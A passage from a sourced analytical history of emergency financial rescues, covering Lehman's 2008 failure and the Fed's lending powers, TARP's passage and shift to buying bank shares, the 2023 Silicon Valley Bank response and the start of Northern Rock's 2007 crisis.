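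Paulson had some warning of this. Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, told Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* that Paulson had called him the previous week about the shareholder rules. Darling said he told Paulson it was a matter for the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator, and that he would not expose British taxpayers to an American bank's risks. The Bank of England thought British banks were seriously short of capital, according to the Taipei Times (2009), and John Gieve, a deputy governor, thought the bid was "crackers". The British wanted a large guarantee from private firms or the US Treasury before they would approve the bid.

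That afternoon Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told Lehman's executives that the firm had to file for bankruptcy. Lehman's parent company filed at 1:45 a.m. on Monday 15 September.

Barclays still bought part of Lehman that week. CNNMoney's *Lehman throws in the keys* (2008) reports that it paid $250 million for the businesses it wanted and $1.29 billion, a price reduced later, for the headquarters and two data centers. The FSA approved this deal in four hours. After the bankruptcy, Barclays could choose what to buy and no longer had to guarantee all of Lehman's trading.

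### Why the method worked only once

| | LTCM, 1998 | Lehman, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | over $125 billion | about $600 billion |
| What the firms had to fund | $3.6 billion of new capital | a large pool of risky assets |
| Condition of the firms | recent trading losses, but solvent | heavy losses, with Merrill Lynch near failure |
| Guarantee before completion | none needed | needed for 30 to 60 days |
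| Outcome | agreement in under two days | bankruptcy in under three days |

In 1998 the creditors had a financial interest in rescuing LTCM. Some expected to lose $300 million to $500 million each if it defaulted, and most could prevent this by investing about $300 million that they might get back. The group was also small enough to reach an agreement in one room. LTCM had more than 75 creditors and trading partners, but the 16 largest took part in the talks, and the deal could go ahead even if two of them refused.

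The rescuers were also healthier in 1998 than in 2008. Haubrich cites a study by Craig Furfine showing that banks that had dealt with LTCM could still borrow overnight from other banks after news of the fund's losses came out, which suggests that the lenders did not doubt their solvency. In 2008 nearly every firm had large losses of its own, so a bad investment in Lehman could have endangered any rescuer.

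Even so, the Lehman deal failed because Barclays could not get a shareholder vote in time, not because the firms refused to pay. They had tentatively agreed to pay, though nobody can know whether they would have done so. Buffett's bid for LTCM had also failed because there was too little time for the fund's investors to approve it. But in 1998 the creditors had a second plan that did not need an outside buyer, while officials had no comparable plan for Lehman once Barclays was out. LTCM's creditors were also the firms most able to force it into default, and once they had agreed to invest, they had good reason to wait five days for the money to arrive. Two cases cannot establish which difference mattered most, especially since Lehman was the harder case in every row of the table.

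### Could the Fed lawfully have lent to Lehman?

Without a buyer, only a loan from the Fed could have kept Lehman open on Monday. Former Fed officials and their main critic agree that Section 13(3) did not then require a borrower to be solvent. They disagree about whether Lehman had enough collateral.

Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman in 2008, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that the only way to save Lehman would have been to break the law. He said Lehman relied on hundreds of billions of dollars of credit and would have needed backing for all its obligations to stop the run. Much of its property and mortgage portfolio was losing value, and without a buyer the Fed could not know how long it would have to lend or who would repay it. Alvarez and Dudley add that a loan too small to restore confidence would only have paid the creditors who left first.

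In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, the economist Laurence Ball (2016) disputes this using Lehman's accounts and the records that official investigators collected. At realistic values, Lehman had about $570 billion of assets and owed about the same amount, including $115 billion that was unsecured and not due for at least a year. In Ball's worst case, every other creditor demands payment at once and Lehman can sell nothing. It would then have to borrow $455 billion and could pledge all $570 billion of its assets as collateral. The assets would cover the loan unless they lost more than about a fifth of their value.

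Ball's main estimate is much smaller. He calculates that $88 billion would have kept Lehman running for weeks or months, though he calls the exercise speculative. Lehman had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed already accepted as collateral in the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, a program it had opened to investment banks in March. The Fed refused to let Lehman's London business borrow from this program, but from 21 September it allowed those of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch to do so.

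The two sides also disagree about Lehman's solvency. Bank of America's figure of $60 billion to $70 billion was the total value of the doubtful assets. Ball cites estimates that Lehman had overvalued such assets by $15 billion to $30 billion, which would put its true equity between minus $2 billion and $13 billion. Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply to Ball, doubts both that Lehman was solvent and that a loan would have limited the crisis.

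Ball also argues that the law was not the real reason for the decision. He found no discussion of legal barriers in the records from before the bankruptcy. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds". On 7 October he said for the first time that Lehman had lacked collateral. He later told the FCIC that he regretted not being more straightforward in September. The lack of a written record proves little by itself, since officials can take legal advice orally, as Fed officials did in 1932. But when the FCIC asked Bernanke for the size of Lehman's collateral shortfall in dollars, he gave no figure, and Alvarez and Dudley do not give one either.

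Ball makes a strong case that the Fed could legally have made Lehman a large loan, but it is less clear that the loan would have stopped the run. He replies that even a failed rescue would have given Barclays time to hold its shareholder vote, or Lehman time to carry out the six-month wind-down its executives had begun planning on 14 September.

In his account, Paulson made the decision, partly because he had been criticized for earlier rescues and did not want to be "Mr. Bailout". Fed officials deferred to him although the law then gave him no say over their lending.

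## TARP: rejected on 29 September 2008, law on 3 October

On the evening of 18 September 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for money to buy the mortgage assets that were weakening the country's banks. Congress created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) 15 days later, after the House of Representatives first voted it down. Ten days after the law passed, the Treasury made its first large commitment under TARP, to buy shares in banks instead.

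### Why Paulson went to Congress

Phillip Swagel, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, describes these weeks from inside the department in *The Financial Crisis* (2009), and concedes that readers will find his account defensive. Treasury officials had listed their options that spring, including a fund to buy bank assets, but they saw no chance that Congress would approve one. They thought Congress would act only once Paulson and Bernanke could say that a collapse was close, and by then it might be too late to prevent it. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, three of Swagel's colleagues, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), give another reason for waiting. They recall a fear that a refusal by Congress to grant emergency powers might itself bring the markets down.

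In the week Lehman failed, officials no longer had to exaggerate the danger. The Reserve Fund, a money market fund, lost so much on Lehman's debt that its shares fell below their fixed price of $1. Investors treat money market funds much like bank accounts, and they withdrew about $200 billion from them between 5 and 19 September. The funds then stopped buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that many companies rely on for cash, and some companies told the Treasury they might not be able to pay their staff.

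On 17 September Paulson told his staff that any large rescue needed the explicit endorsement of Congress. He would not look for a loophole, such as reinterpreting a July housing law to use $300 billion that Congress had authorized for refinancing mortgages. The Treasury already had the power to guarantee money market funds, and it did so on the morning of 19 September, using its own emergency reserve. TARP took another two weeks because it needed a new law.

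### From three pages to 110

The Treasury sent Congress its three-page draft on Saturday 20 September. It asked for $700 billion to spend over two years on "mortgage-related assets", on whatever terms the Secretary chose. Apart from reports to Congress, the draft included almost no oversight. Under section 8, the Secretary's decisions could "not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Swagel says the Treasury meant the draft as a starting point, and that making it so sparse was a mistake.

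Congress added a special inspector general, an oversight panel and audits by the Government Accountability Office to TARP. It released the money in stages, and the last $350 billion depended on a further decision by Congress. It also limited executive pay at participating firms and required them to give the government warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a set price.

Members of both parties objected to the plan. In the House debate, opponents called it too expensive, complained that it was designed behind closed doors and predicted that it would fail, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Asset Repurchase Measure Fails* (2008). Many economists thought the plan could work only if the Treasury paid banks more than their assets were worth, which would be a hidden gift at taxpayers' expense. Swagel replied that the announcement alone would raise prices, so even a fair price would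 be higher than banks could have got before.

In mid-September Senator Charles Schumer had proposed that the government buy preferred stock in banks, as the RFC did in 1933. Calomiris and Khan (2015) point out in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* that Congress called no independent witnesses with other ideas during the weeks it considered TARP. The hearings dealt only with Paulson's plan.

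### Two votes in the House

Negotiators for the Treasury and both parties' leaders reached a deal late on Saturday 27 September. They published the 110-page bill on Sunday evening, as PBS News Hour (2008) reported, and the House voted on Monday. Members could not offer amendments, as in 1933. *Rules Wrap Up* (2008), by the House Rules Committee's Republicans, lists their failed motions to allow some. But this time the party leaders could not get enough members to vote for the bill, and the House rejected it.

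| | Yes, 29 September | No, 29 September | Yes, 3 October | No, 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 140 | 95 | 172 | 63 |
| Republicans | 65 | 133 | 91 | 108 |
| Total | 205 | 228 | 263 | 171 |

The House rejected the bill five weeks before an election. Brookings' *The Financial Bailout Bill Heads Back to the House*, written between the two votes, attributed the defeat to members' ideology and their concern about keeping their seats. Of the 41 incumbents most at risk of losing, only nine voted yes.

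The S&P 500 share index fell 8.79 percent on 29 September and the Dow Jones fell 6.98 percent, or 777.68 points, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008). Shares were already falling before the House announced the result, so the vote did not cause the whole loss. *The $700 Billion Bailout*, by the economist Carlos Ramírez, examines prices minute by minute. At about 1:50 p.m., when it became clear that the bill had failed, the S&P 500 dropped almost 1 percent within minutes. It kept falling all afternoon, and large banks fell more than the market as a whole. The sudden drop is good evidence that the vote surprised investors, but it is harder to say how much of the later decline the vote caused.

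The Senate then made the bill more attractive to House members. It raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000, added tax breaks for renewable energy, and extended relief from the Alternative Minimum Tax for another year, CNN reported. Estimates of the tax cuts ranged from $110 billion to $150 billion. The Senate attached all this to a House bill that had originally dealt with insurance for mental illness, according to Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted*. The bill needed 60 votes to pass (Congressional Record, 2008) and got 74, with 25 against. The vote took place at 9:22 p.m. on 1 October, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008).

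On 3 October the House first had to approve the terms of debate, which it did by 223 votes to 205, with 20 Republicans in favor (ProPublica, *House Vote 680*). The terms blocked an amendment by Steven LaTourette, an Ohio Republican, that would have cut the program from $700 billion to $250 billion. The House then passed the bill by a margin of 92 votes (ProPublica, *House Vote 681*), and President George W. Bush signed it the same day.

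Congress had taken about as long over another rescue that summer. On 13 July Paulson asked for the power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, and he got it 17 days later, on 30 July. Congress passed both laws very quickly by its usual standards, but far more slowly than the Emergency Banking Act of 1933. It passed that act in a day, with the banks already closed, whereas the markets stayed open during the 2008 debates.

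### Did the fall in share prices change votes?

Between the two votes, 58 members switched from no to yes, 33 of them Democrats and 25 Republicans. One Democrat, Jim McDermott of Washington, switched from yes to no, and a Republican who had missed the first vote voted yes on the second. The bill would have passed even if just 13 of the 58 had switched.

Many people credit the fall in share prices with getting the bill passed. Calomiris and Khan write that it wore down some of the resistance in Congress, and several of the members who switched their votes to yes agreed. Howard Coble, a North Carolina Republican, told The Washington Times (2008) that calls to his office had run nine to one against the bill before the fall and then reversed. But Bill Young, a Florida Republican, received more than 3,000 messages, overwhelmingly against the bill, and voted no both times.

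Fox News' *Converts to Bailout Bill Numbered 58 in House* collected other members' reasons for switching. Car dealers and other local businesses complained to members that they could not get credit. Seven Californians heeded their state treasurer's warning that the state would run out of cash by the end of the month. Thirteen members of the Congressional Black Caucus switched, many after talking to Barack Obama, then the Democratic candidate for president, who promised help for homeowners. Joe Knollenberg of Michigan heard from the head of General Motors and from more bank presidents than he had spoken to in his life. Democratic leaders said the tax cuts had made little difference, but The Washington Times reported that the cuts and the higher deposit insurance limit had won over many Republicans.

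These members were explaining an unpopular vote a month before an election, so they had good reason to mention frightened constituents rather than lobbyists. Statistical studies avoid this problem by looking at which members switched, not at the reasons they gave.

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009), in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, compared members who switched from no to yes with the others who had voted no on 29 September. Conservatives were less likely to switch. Members were more likely to switch if their districts had more mortgage defaults or more people working in finance. Among Democrats, those with more constituents earning over $200,000 a year were also more likely to switch. This is consistent with the stock market fall changing votes, since such households own the most shares, but rich districts differ from others in many ways.

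Mian and colleagues also found that members who had received more money from the financial industry over the years were more likely to vote yes on 3 October, even after allowing for ideology and for finance jobs in the district. That could mean that the industry gave to politicians who already agreed with it. But past contributions made almost no difference to the votes of 24 members who were not running again, which suggests that money influenced members who still needed to raise more. The group is small, and the economists are cautious about the result.

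Ramírez found little sign that unemployment or foreclosures in a district explained why members switched their votes. He found that contributions from the American Bankers Association did, especially for less powerful members. The association, which mostly represents small and medium-sized banks, had lobbied hard for the higher deposit insurance limit. He treats the contributions as a rough measure of which members its lobbyists would have called that week. If he is right, adding the higher limit to the bill won some of the votes that people attribute to the stock market's fall.

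He also points out that every member saw the same crash, so it cannot explain why some switched and others did not. For the same reason, studies that compare members with each other cannot show how much the crash moved all of them. These studies also predicted individual votes poorly. Before the second vote, a group of political scientists picked the 16 Republicans they thought most likely to switch, and three of them did, according to Good Authority's *Is That a 700 Billion Bazooka in Your Pocket*. Picking names at random would have found about two.

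The crash probably changed some votes, since members said it did and the timing fits. But the bill, the lobbying and local credit conditions also changed in the same four days, and because only 13 members needed to switch, any one of those changes might have been enough to pass the bill.

### Why the Treasury bought bank shares instead

The new law did not calm the markets. In the week after it passed, the Dow Jones fell 18 percent. The premium that banks charged each other for one-month loans rose from about 2.5 percentage points to almost 3.5.

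The Treasury had planned to buy mortgage assets through reverse auctions, in which banks would compete to sell by offering lower prices. The auctions were slow to set up because there were more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, each based on a different pool of loans. Officials expected to buy a few hundred million dollars of assets in the first auctions, in December, and later perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Swagel estimated that spending the money at that rate could take two years or more. Jester and colleagues put the banks' distressed assets at about $2 trillion, so even hundreds of billions might not have been enough.

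Some conditions Congress had added made pricing harder. Suppose an asset is worth $10 and the seller must also hand over warrants on its own shares worth $2. The seller will ask for $12. Another bank's warrants would have a different value, so the Treasury could not tell which of the two bids offered the assets at a lower price. Calomiris and Khan add that the Act required the Treasury both to give homeowners as much help as possible and to protect taxpayers. If the Treasury had owned the mortgages, it would have had to decide how much of the homeowners' debt to forgive. Some officials also worried that low auction prices would make other banks look insolvent.

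Buying shares in banks was simpler than buying their assets, because the Treasury could offer every bank the same terms. It also did more per dollar. A dollar spent on assets removes a dollar of assets from a bank's books, while Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending.

The Act let Paulson buy bank shares because it defined "troubled assets" in two ways. The first definition covered mortgages and securities based on them. The second covered "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, found "necessary to promote financial market stability". Bank shares are financial instruments, so Paulson did not need to go back to Congress. Calomiris and Khan call this authority almost an afterthought and a bit hard to find in the text. Many members of Congress may not have realized that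 the Act permitted share purchases.

It is harder to say whether Paulson misled Congress. Swagel insists that TARP was not a bait-and-switch and that Paulson meant to buy assets. He also says Congress would never have approved a plan to buy bank shares, because House Republicans would have seen it as nationalization and Democrats would not have passed it alone. This is plausible, but Congress never voted on such a plan.

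Jester and colleagues complicate his account, writing that between the two House votes, they and Bernanke told Paulson that the crisis would probably require putting capital into banks. Paulson agreed, and told Bush so. On the day the law passed, he asked his staff how soon they could start buying assets, and also told them to find a way to put equity into banks. Both accounts are consistent with Paulson still wanting to buy assets while already expecting to do more, but not with his thinking of buying shares only after the law had passed. The roll calls cannot settle this, because the text that members voted on allowed both asset and share purchases.

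### The nine banks and the end of the original plan

Treasury staff wrote most of the terms for the share purchases in four days, from Thursday 9 October to Monday 13 October. That Monday, a public holiday, Paulson called the chief executives of nine large banks to the Treasury. Together the banks held about 55 percent of US banking assets. Officials explained the offer to all nine executives at once and asked for an answer that day. They had set aside nine offices so that each could talk privately with his board and lawyers.

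All nine accepted, for a total of $125 billion. The Treasury had no legal power to make a bank take its money, so it made the terms generous. It bought preferred stock paying 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that, and let the banks keep paying dividends to other shareholders. Goldman Sachs, one of the nine, had just agreed to pay Warren Buffett 10 percent and given him far more warrants than the Treasury got. Swagel says most of the chief executives needed little persuasion, but Calomiris and Khan say Paulson effectively forced the largest banks to take part, including some that did not need the money.

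The FDIC also agreed to guarantee new bank debt from 14 October, using the systemic risk exception. Paulson and the Fed had pressed for this because new capital alone might not stop a run. Studies differ on how much these measures achieved.

The auction team kept working, and on 26 October it told Paulson that the purchases were feasible. By then he had set aside $250 billion of the first $350 billion for bank shares, and AIG needed more money. His staff thought asset purchases would need at least $200 billion to make a difference. On 12 November, 40 days after the law passed, he announced that TARP would not buy troubled assets.

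The change hurt the Treasury's standing in Congress, whose approval it still needed for the second $350 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel asked in its first two reports what the Treasury's strategy was and got no clear answer, according to its *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* (2009). Swagel writes that by early November officials seriously doubted whether Congress would release the rest, and knew they could not again ask for money for one purpose and spend it on another.

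## The Silicon Valley Bank weekend of March 2023

On Friday 10 March 2023, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and the FDIC at first protected only the bank's insured deposits. On Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that they would protect every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had failed that day. The Fed also offered loans to other banks on unusually generous terms. In 2008 the Treasury needed 15 days to get TARP through Congress, but in 2023 officials already had the powers they used.

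### What the FDIC decided on Friday

SVB was the 16th largest US bank, with $209 billion in assets. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, and many kept far more than the insured $250,000 in their accounts. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its bonds. On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and was looking for new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, and the bank could not pay the roughly $100 billion more it expected them to demand on Friday.

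The Fed warned the FDIC on Thursday evening that SVB might fail. Regulators normally close a bank after business hours. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*, a 2025 paper by Arseneau, Klee and two other Fed economists, calls SVB's midday closure "highly unusual". The state regulator closed the bank under a standing power in section 592 of California's Financial Code, according to Contra Costa News, and named the FDIC as receiver.

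The FDIC then followed the least-cost rule. It created a new bank, the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara, and moved the insured deposits there so that customers could reach them by Monday. According to InvestmentNews' *Silicon Valley Bank collapses, enters FDIC receivership* (2023), uninsured depositors would get a receivership certificate. The FDIC planned to pay them part of their money as early as Monday, but depositors did not know how much they would eventually recover. About 88 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to GAO, so the FDIC's action on Friday left most of the bank's deposits without full protection.

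The FDIC could legally do little more that morning, because it had no buyer and officials had not yet invoked the systemic risk exception. The heads of the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC had begun talking informally on Thursday evening about whether SVB's failure might have wider consequences. On Saturday, their staff started work on recommending the exception.

### From closure to announcement: 54 hours

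GAO's review *Bank Regulation* (2023), published seven weeks later, gives the time of day for most of the main steps. The table shows them in Washington time.

| Time | Step | Hours since SVB closed |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 11:15 a.m. | California closes SVB | 0 |
| Saturday, 8:15 p.m. | FDIC begins marketing SVB to bidders | 33 |
| Sunday, 10:30 a.m. | Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen says on television that officials are working to help depositors | 46¼ |
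| Sunday, 1:30 p.m. | Fed's Board meets and votes to recommend the exception | 49¼ |
| Sunday, 3:30 p.m. | Bids for SVB are due | 51¼ |
| Sunday, 5:00–5:20 p.m. | FDIC's board votes to recommend the exception | 53 |
| Sunday, 5:56 p.m. | Yellen approves the exception for both banks | 53⅔ |
| Sunday, 6:15 p.m. | The three agencies announce their decisions | 54 |

By the clock, the announcement came 55 hours after the closure, but only 54 hours had passed because daylight saving time began early on Sunday. GAO gives a time zone only for the bidding deadline, which was 2:30 p.m. Central time, but Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Bank Fails, Enters FDIC Receivership* (2023) confirms that SVB closed at 11:15 a.m. Washington time, not California time. The article is stamped 4:50 p.m. UTC, which was 11:50 a.m. in Washington and 8:50 a.m. in California.

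Officials protected all of SVB's depositors about three days after the FDIC first heard, on Thursday evening, that the bank might fail. They protected all of Signature's depositors about two days after the Fed told the FDIC, late on Friday afternoon, that Signature had overdrawn its account.

The last legal steps went quickly. By 5:45 p.m. the Treasury had both boards' written recommendations, and Yellen gave her approval 11 minutes later. She already knew the case, because Treasury staff had been briefing her all weekend, and she had consulted President Joe Biden. The Fed and the FDIC had also exchanged drafts, and FDIC lawyers had shown the Treasury their draft before their board met. GAO's timeline gives only the times of votes and signatures, so it doesn't show when officials made up their minds.

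### Why officials changed course by Sunday

The FDIC may have needed the exception because it tried and failed to sell SVB. The order of events only partly supports this explanation, because the Fed's Board voted two hours before the bids were due.

The FDIC drew up a list of 24 potential bidders on Friday but did not open the sale to them until Saturday evening. Bidders had about 18 hours to examine a $209 billion bank and make an offer. GAO counts three bids, two of them invalid because the bidders' boards had not approved them. FDIC chairman Martin Gruenberg told Congress about only two, one of them invalid, according to Fox Business' *FDIC official says agency was slow to sell failed SVB*. In both accounts, there was one valid bid, and it failed the least-cost test.

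Even a successful bid might not have helped most depositors, because the FDIC had offered only the insured deposits for sale. Once officials could protect all deposits, the FDIC restarted the sale on new terms. Fox Business reports that the agency could then offer to share a buyer's losses and that it received more than 27 bids.

In American Banker's *FDIC's Hill*, Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, argues that regulators should have tried harder to sell SVB immediately, perhaps with the White House's help, because the public search for a buyer damaged what was left of the bank. The FDIC's inspector general later found that the agency had not met its staffing and technology needs for such a failure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC not ready to handle regional bank failures* (2024). That finding makes Hill's criticism more plausible, but it doesn't show that a buyer would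 have taken all the deposits that weekend without the exception, which Hill and the rest of the FDIC board voted for unanimously.

Signature's failure was a stronger reason to change course. The New York bank had about $110 billion in assets and did a lot of business with cryptocurrency firms. Customers withdrew a fifth of its deposits on Friday. FDIC examiners had criticized the bank earlier but did not sharply lower its rating until the day before it failed. New York's regulator closed Signature on Sunday, saying it was short of cash and insolvent. The FDIC moved all of Signature's deposits straight into a bridge bank, whereas at SVB it had first transferred only the insured deposits.

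By then officials also had evidence of harm outside banking. Several of SVB's business customers had been unable to pay their staff at the end of the week. Payroll companies used SVB to process wages, so some workers whose employers banked elsewhere were also paid late. Some firms sold their claims on uninsured deposits for 90 cents on the dollar to raise cash for payroll.

An exception on Friday might have spared these firms two days of uncertainty. Whether it would have saved Signature is much less clear, because its customers were already withdrawing their money that day.

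### The case for protecting every deposit

GAO groups the arguments that the Fed and the FDIC made for using the exception under six bases:

| Basis | What officials expected under the least-cost rule | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit outflows | Uninsured depositors would run from other banks | Several banks were struggling to meet withdrawals on 10 March |
| Liquidity pressure | Banks would run short of cash and fail | Data that supervisors collected from banks over the weekend |
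| Reduced credit availability | Banks would lend less and charge more | Past crises, and banks turning to more expensive funding |
| Corporate disruptions | Businesses would miss payroll and payments to suppliers | Firms that had already missed payroll |
| Reduced market confidence | Investors would avoid similar banks | Regional bank shares had their worst week since 2009 |
| Broader economic effects | Growth would weaken and unemployment would rise | Economic theory and earlier banking crises |

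Most of these six reasons depend on the first, that losses at SVB and Signature would start runs at other banks. Officials had direct evidence that deposits were already leaving other banks and that the failure was disrupting businesses, but their forecasts for lending and employment relied more on past crises.

Treasury staff did their own checks, reviewing banks' public accounts and speaking to asset managers and venture capital investors. The venture capital investors were a useful source on how SVB's failure was affecting its customers, but many had a financial interest in a rescue.

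Fed staff considered protecting only part of each uninsured deposit. They concluded that this would help somewhat, but that large depositor losses would still significantly damage financial markets. They also warned that full protection could increase moral hazard, and admitted that they did not know what it would cost the FDIC. On 28 March, the FDIC estimated that the two failures would cost its fund $22.5 billion, including $19.2 billion for protecting uninsured deposits. It would recover that $19.2 billion from other banks. The agencies did not protect the two banks' shareholders or some of their bondholders, and they removed senior managers.

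### The Bank Term Funding Program

Protecting depositors at two failed banks did not give cash to other banks, many of which also held bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. Alongside the depositor protection, the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP), which let banks borrow against those bonds at face value, the amount the issuer repays at maturity.

Suppose a bank owns a government bond with a face value of $100 that would sell for $85 today. If depositors want their money, the bank can sell the bond, but it must then record a $15 loss. The discount window had been lending between 92 and 99 percent of the market value of such bonds, so at 95 percent the bank could borrow about $81. Under the Bank Term Funding Program, it could borrow $100, keep the bond and avoid recording a loss. Banks could also tell depositors they had access to this money, which might discourage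 a run even if they never borrowed any.

The loans lasted up to a year at a fixed interest rate, 0.1 percentage points above a market measure of expected overnight rates. Banks could repay early without a penalty. They could pledge only Treasury bonds and other securities that the Fed was allowed to buy, and only if they already owned them on 12 March. Without that cutoff date, a bank could have bought a bond for $85 and borrowed $100 against it.

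Section 13(3) required the program to pass several tests. Fed staff argued in a memorandum on Sunday that it did:

- Circumstances were unusual and exigent, because the run had spread from SVB to Signature and customers were leaving similar banks.
- Any federally insured bank, savings association or credit union could take part if it was sound enough to use the discount window's main lending program. So could US branches of foreign banks. This met the requirement for broad-based eligibility.
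- Banks could not easily raise money elsewhere, since SVB had set off a panic when it tried.
- Borrowers were not insolvent, because the discount window's main program is open only to banks in generally sound condition.
- The interest rate was a penalty rate, because it was probably well above what banks paid on the deposits they were at risk of losing.
- Taxpayers were protected by high-quality collateral, the Fed's claim on a borrower's other assets and the Treasury's promise to cover losses.

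The solvency test was weaker than it looks because official measures of capital left out some losses on bonds that banks had not yet sold. A bank could pass even if selling all its bonds would have wiped out its capital. The Fed had said in 2008 that Lehman lacked enough collateral for a loan, but in 2023 it deliberately lent more than the collateral's market value, though the collateral was government-backed securities that would pay in full if held to maturity.

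The Treasury pledged $25 billion to cover part of that gap. If the bank in the example failed while its bond was still worth $85, the Fed would be short by $15. The Fed could claim this from the bank's other assets, and the Treasury's pledge would absorb any remaining loss. The pledge came from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress created in the 1930s to support the dollar. Treasury staff argued that preventing wider bank runs fit the fund's purposes. Fed staff calculated that, with the pledge, the Fed would lose nothing even if defaults were widespread.

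The program could open by Monday morning because the Reserve Banks already had accounts, contracts and software for the discount window. About 5,000 of the country's 9,800 banks and credit unions had discount window accounts. If an institution already had a collateral account, its Reserve Bank automatically opened a second one for the BTFP, and a bank could enroll with a standard email. A bank with its paperwork and collateral ready could get the money in as little as 15 minutes. The Fed also lent against bonds at face value, so it did not have to set a price for each one. Pricing had been one of the main obstacles to TARP's planned auctions.

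Officials had less success with the BTFP's interest rate. In December 2023, investors expected the Fed to cut rates, and the program's rate fell below the rate the Fed paid banks on their deposits there. Banks could then profit by borrowing from the program and leaving the money at the Fed. Arseneau and colleagues found that borrowing rose again, partly for this reason, until the Fed set a minimum rate on 24 January 2024.

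The program stopped lending on 11 March 2024. By then 1,804 institutions had borrowed from it, and all of them repaid in full. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) records no losses and about $9 billion in interest and other income.

### Standing powers, with Congress told afterwards

Officials used standing powers to close the banks, create the bridge banks, protect all deposits and set up the lending program, although the FDIC had to apply to the Comptroller of the Currency to charter the bridge banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) lists both the systemic risk exception and the lending program among the decisions its Board approved on 12 March. According to Treasury staff, officials worked on the two measures in parallel.

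These powers still required several bodies to agree. In 2023 both boards were unanimous, so the weekend shows how fast the process can be when nobody with a veto objects. It gives little evidence of how long a serious disagreement would take to settle.

At 7:30 p.m. on Sunday, more than an hour after the announcement, officials described their decisions to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal and state regulators. The Treasury sent its formal notices to Congress on Monday, the day the two bridge banks opened. The Fed's first report to Congress on the BTFP is dated 16 March (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2023). The law requires GAO to review each use of the exception, and GAO published its review of this one in January 2025, 22 months after the decision.

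## Northern Rock in 2007 and Credit Suisse in 2023

American officials already had the powers they used in March 2023. British officials lacked such powers when depositors ran on the mortgage lender Northern Rock in September 2007. Swiss officials also lacked them when customers deserted Credit Suisse the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The British government stopped its run in under four days by guaranteeing deposits, but took another five months to decide who should own the bank. The Swiss government arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS in a little over four days by writing emergency law as it went along, and in late 2026 the courts were still deciding whether part of that law was valid.

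### A mortgage lender with three overseers

Northern Rock had grown in ten years into Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Savers' deposits could not fund such fast growth, so the bank raised most of the money from professional investors, partly by selling them bonds backed by its mortgages. It had to keep selling new bonds and had no good alternative if investors stopped buying.

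Three bodies had shared responsibility for British banks since 1997. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks. The Bank of England looked after the financial system as a whole and could act as a lender of last resort. The Treasury was responsible for financial legislation, and its head, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had to approve a rescue loan. The three had a written agreement on how to coordinate, but none of them could take over a failing bank. Britain had no special process for resolving failed banks, so a failed bank would go through ordinary insolvency, which would freeze its customers' accounts.

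The FSA knew Northern Rock best but supervised it lightly. In early 2006 one of its panels extended the time between major reviews of the bank from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. In June 2007 the FSA let the bank use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed. This lowered the requirement, and the bank announced a bigger dividend the next month.

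In March 2008 the FSA published a summary of its internal auditors' findings, which said that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough on how changing markets could hurt its business. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) also lists too few staff on the case and too little oversight by FSA managers. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that the supervision had been unacceptable. He said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome, as Langton reported in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (2008). Sants had an interest in saying so, but the claim is hard to refute. Tougher supervisors might have made the bank hold more cash, but the markets stayed shut longer than almost anyone had planned for.

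### A month's notice

On 9 August 2007 investors became alarmed about American mortgages, and the markets that funded Northern Rock froze. The FSA contacted the banks it thought were most exposed. Northern Rock replied on 13 August that it would be in serious trouble if the markets did not reopen, and the FSA told the Bank of England and the Treasury the next day. All three authorities knew about the problem a month before the public did.

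They spent most of that month looking for a buyer. Lloyds TSB, a much larger bank, was interested, but it wanted to borrow up to £30 billion from the Bank of England for about two years. Mervyn King, the Bank's governor, thought a central bank should not finance one company's takeover of another. The Chancellor, Alistair Darling, agreed with him, and the talks ended on 10 September. By the end of the year, the Bank had lent Northern Rock about £27 billion, and there was still no buyer. Refusing Lloyds looks like a mistake in hindsight, although Lloyds itself needed government capital in 2008, after it agreed to buy another troubled bank.

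King later told Parliament's Treasury Committee that he had few good choices under the law. He would have preferred to lend in secret, but believed that European rules on market abuse required the bank to disclose the loan, a reading the European Commission disputed. Takeover rules meant that a sale would take weeks and be public. King also worried about moral hazard, as he had told the committee in a letter of 12 September.

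### The loan that started the run

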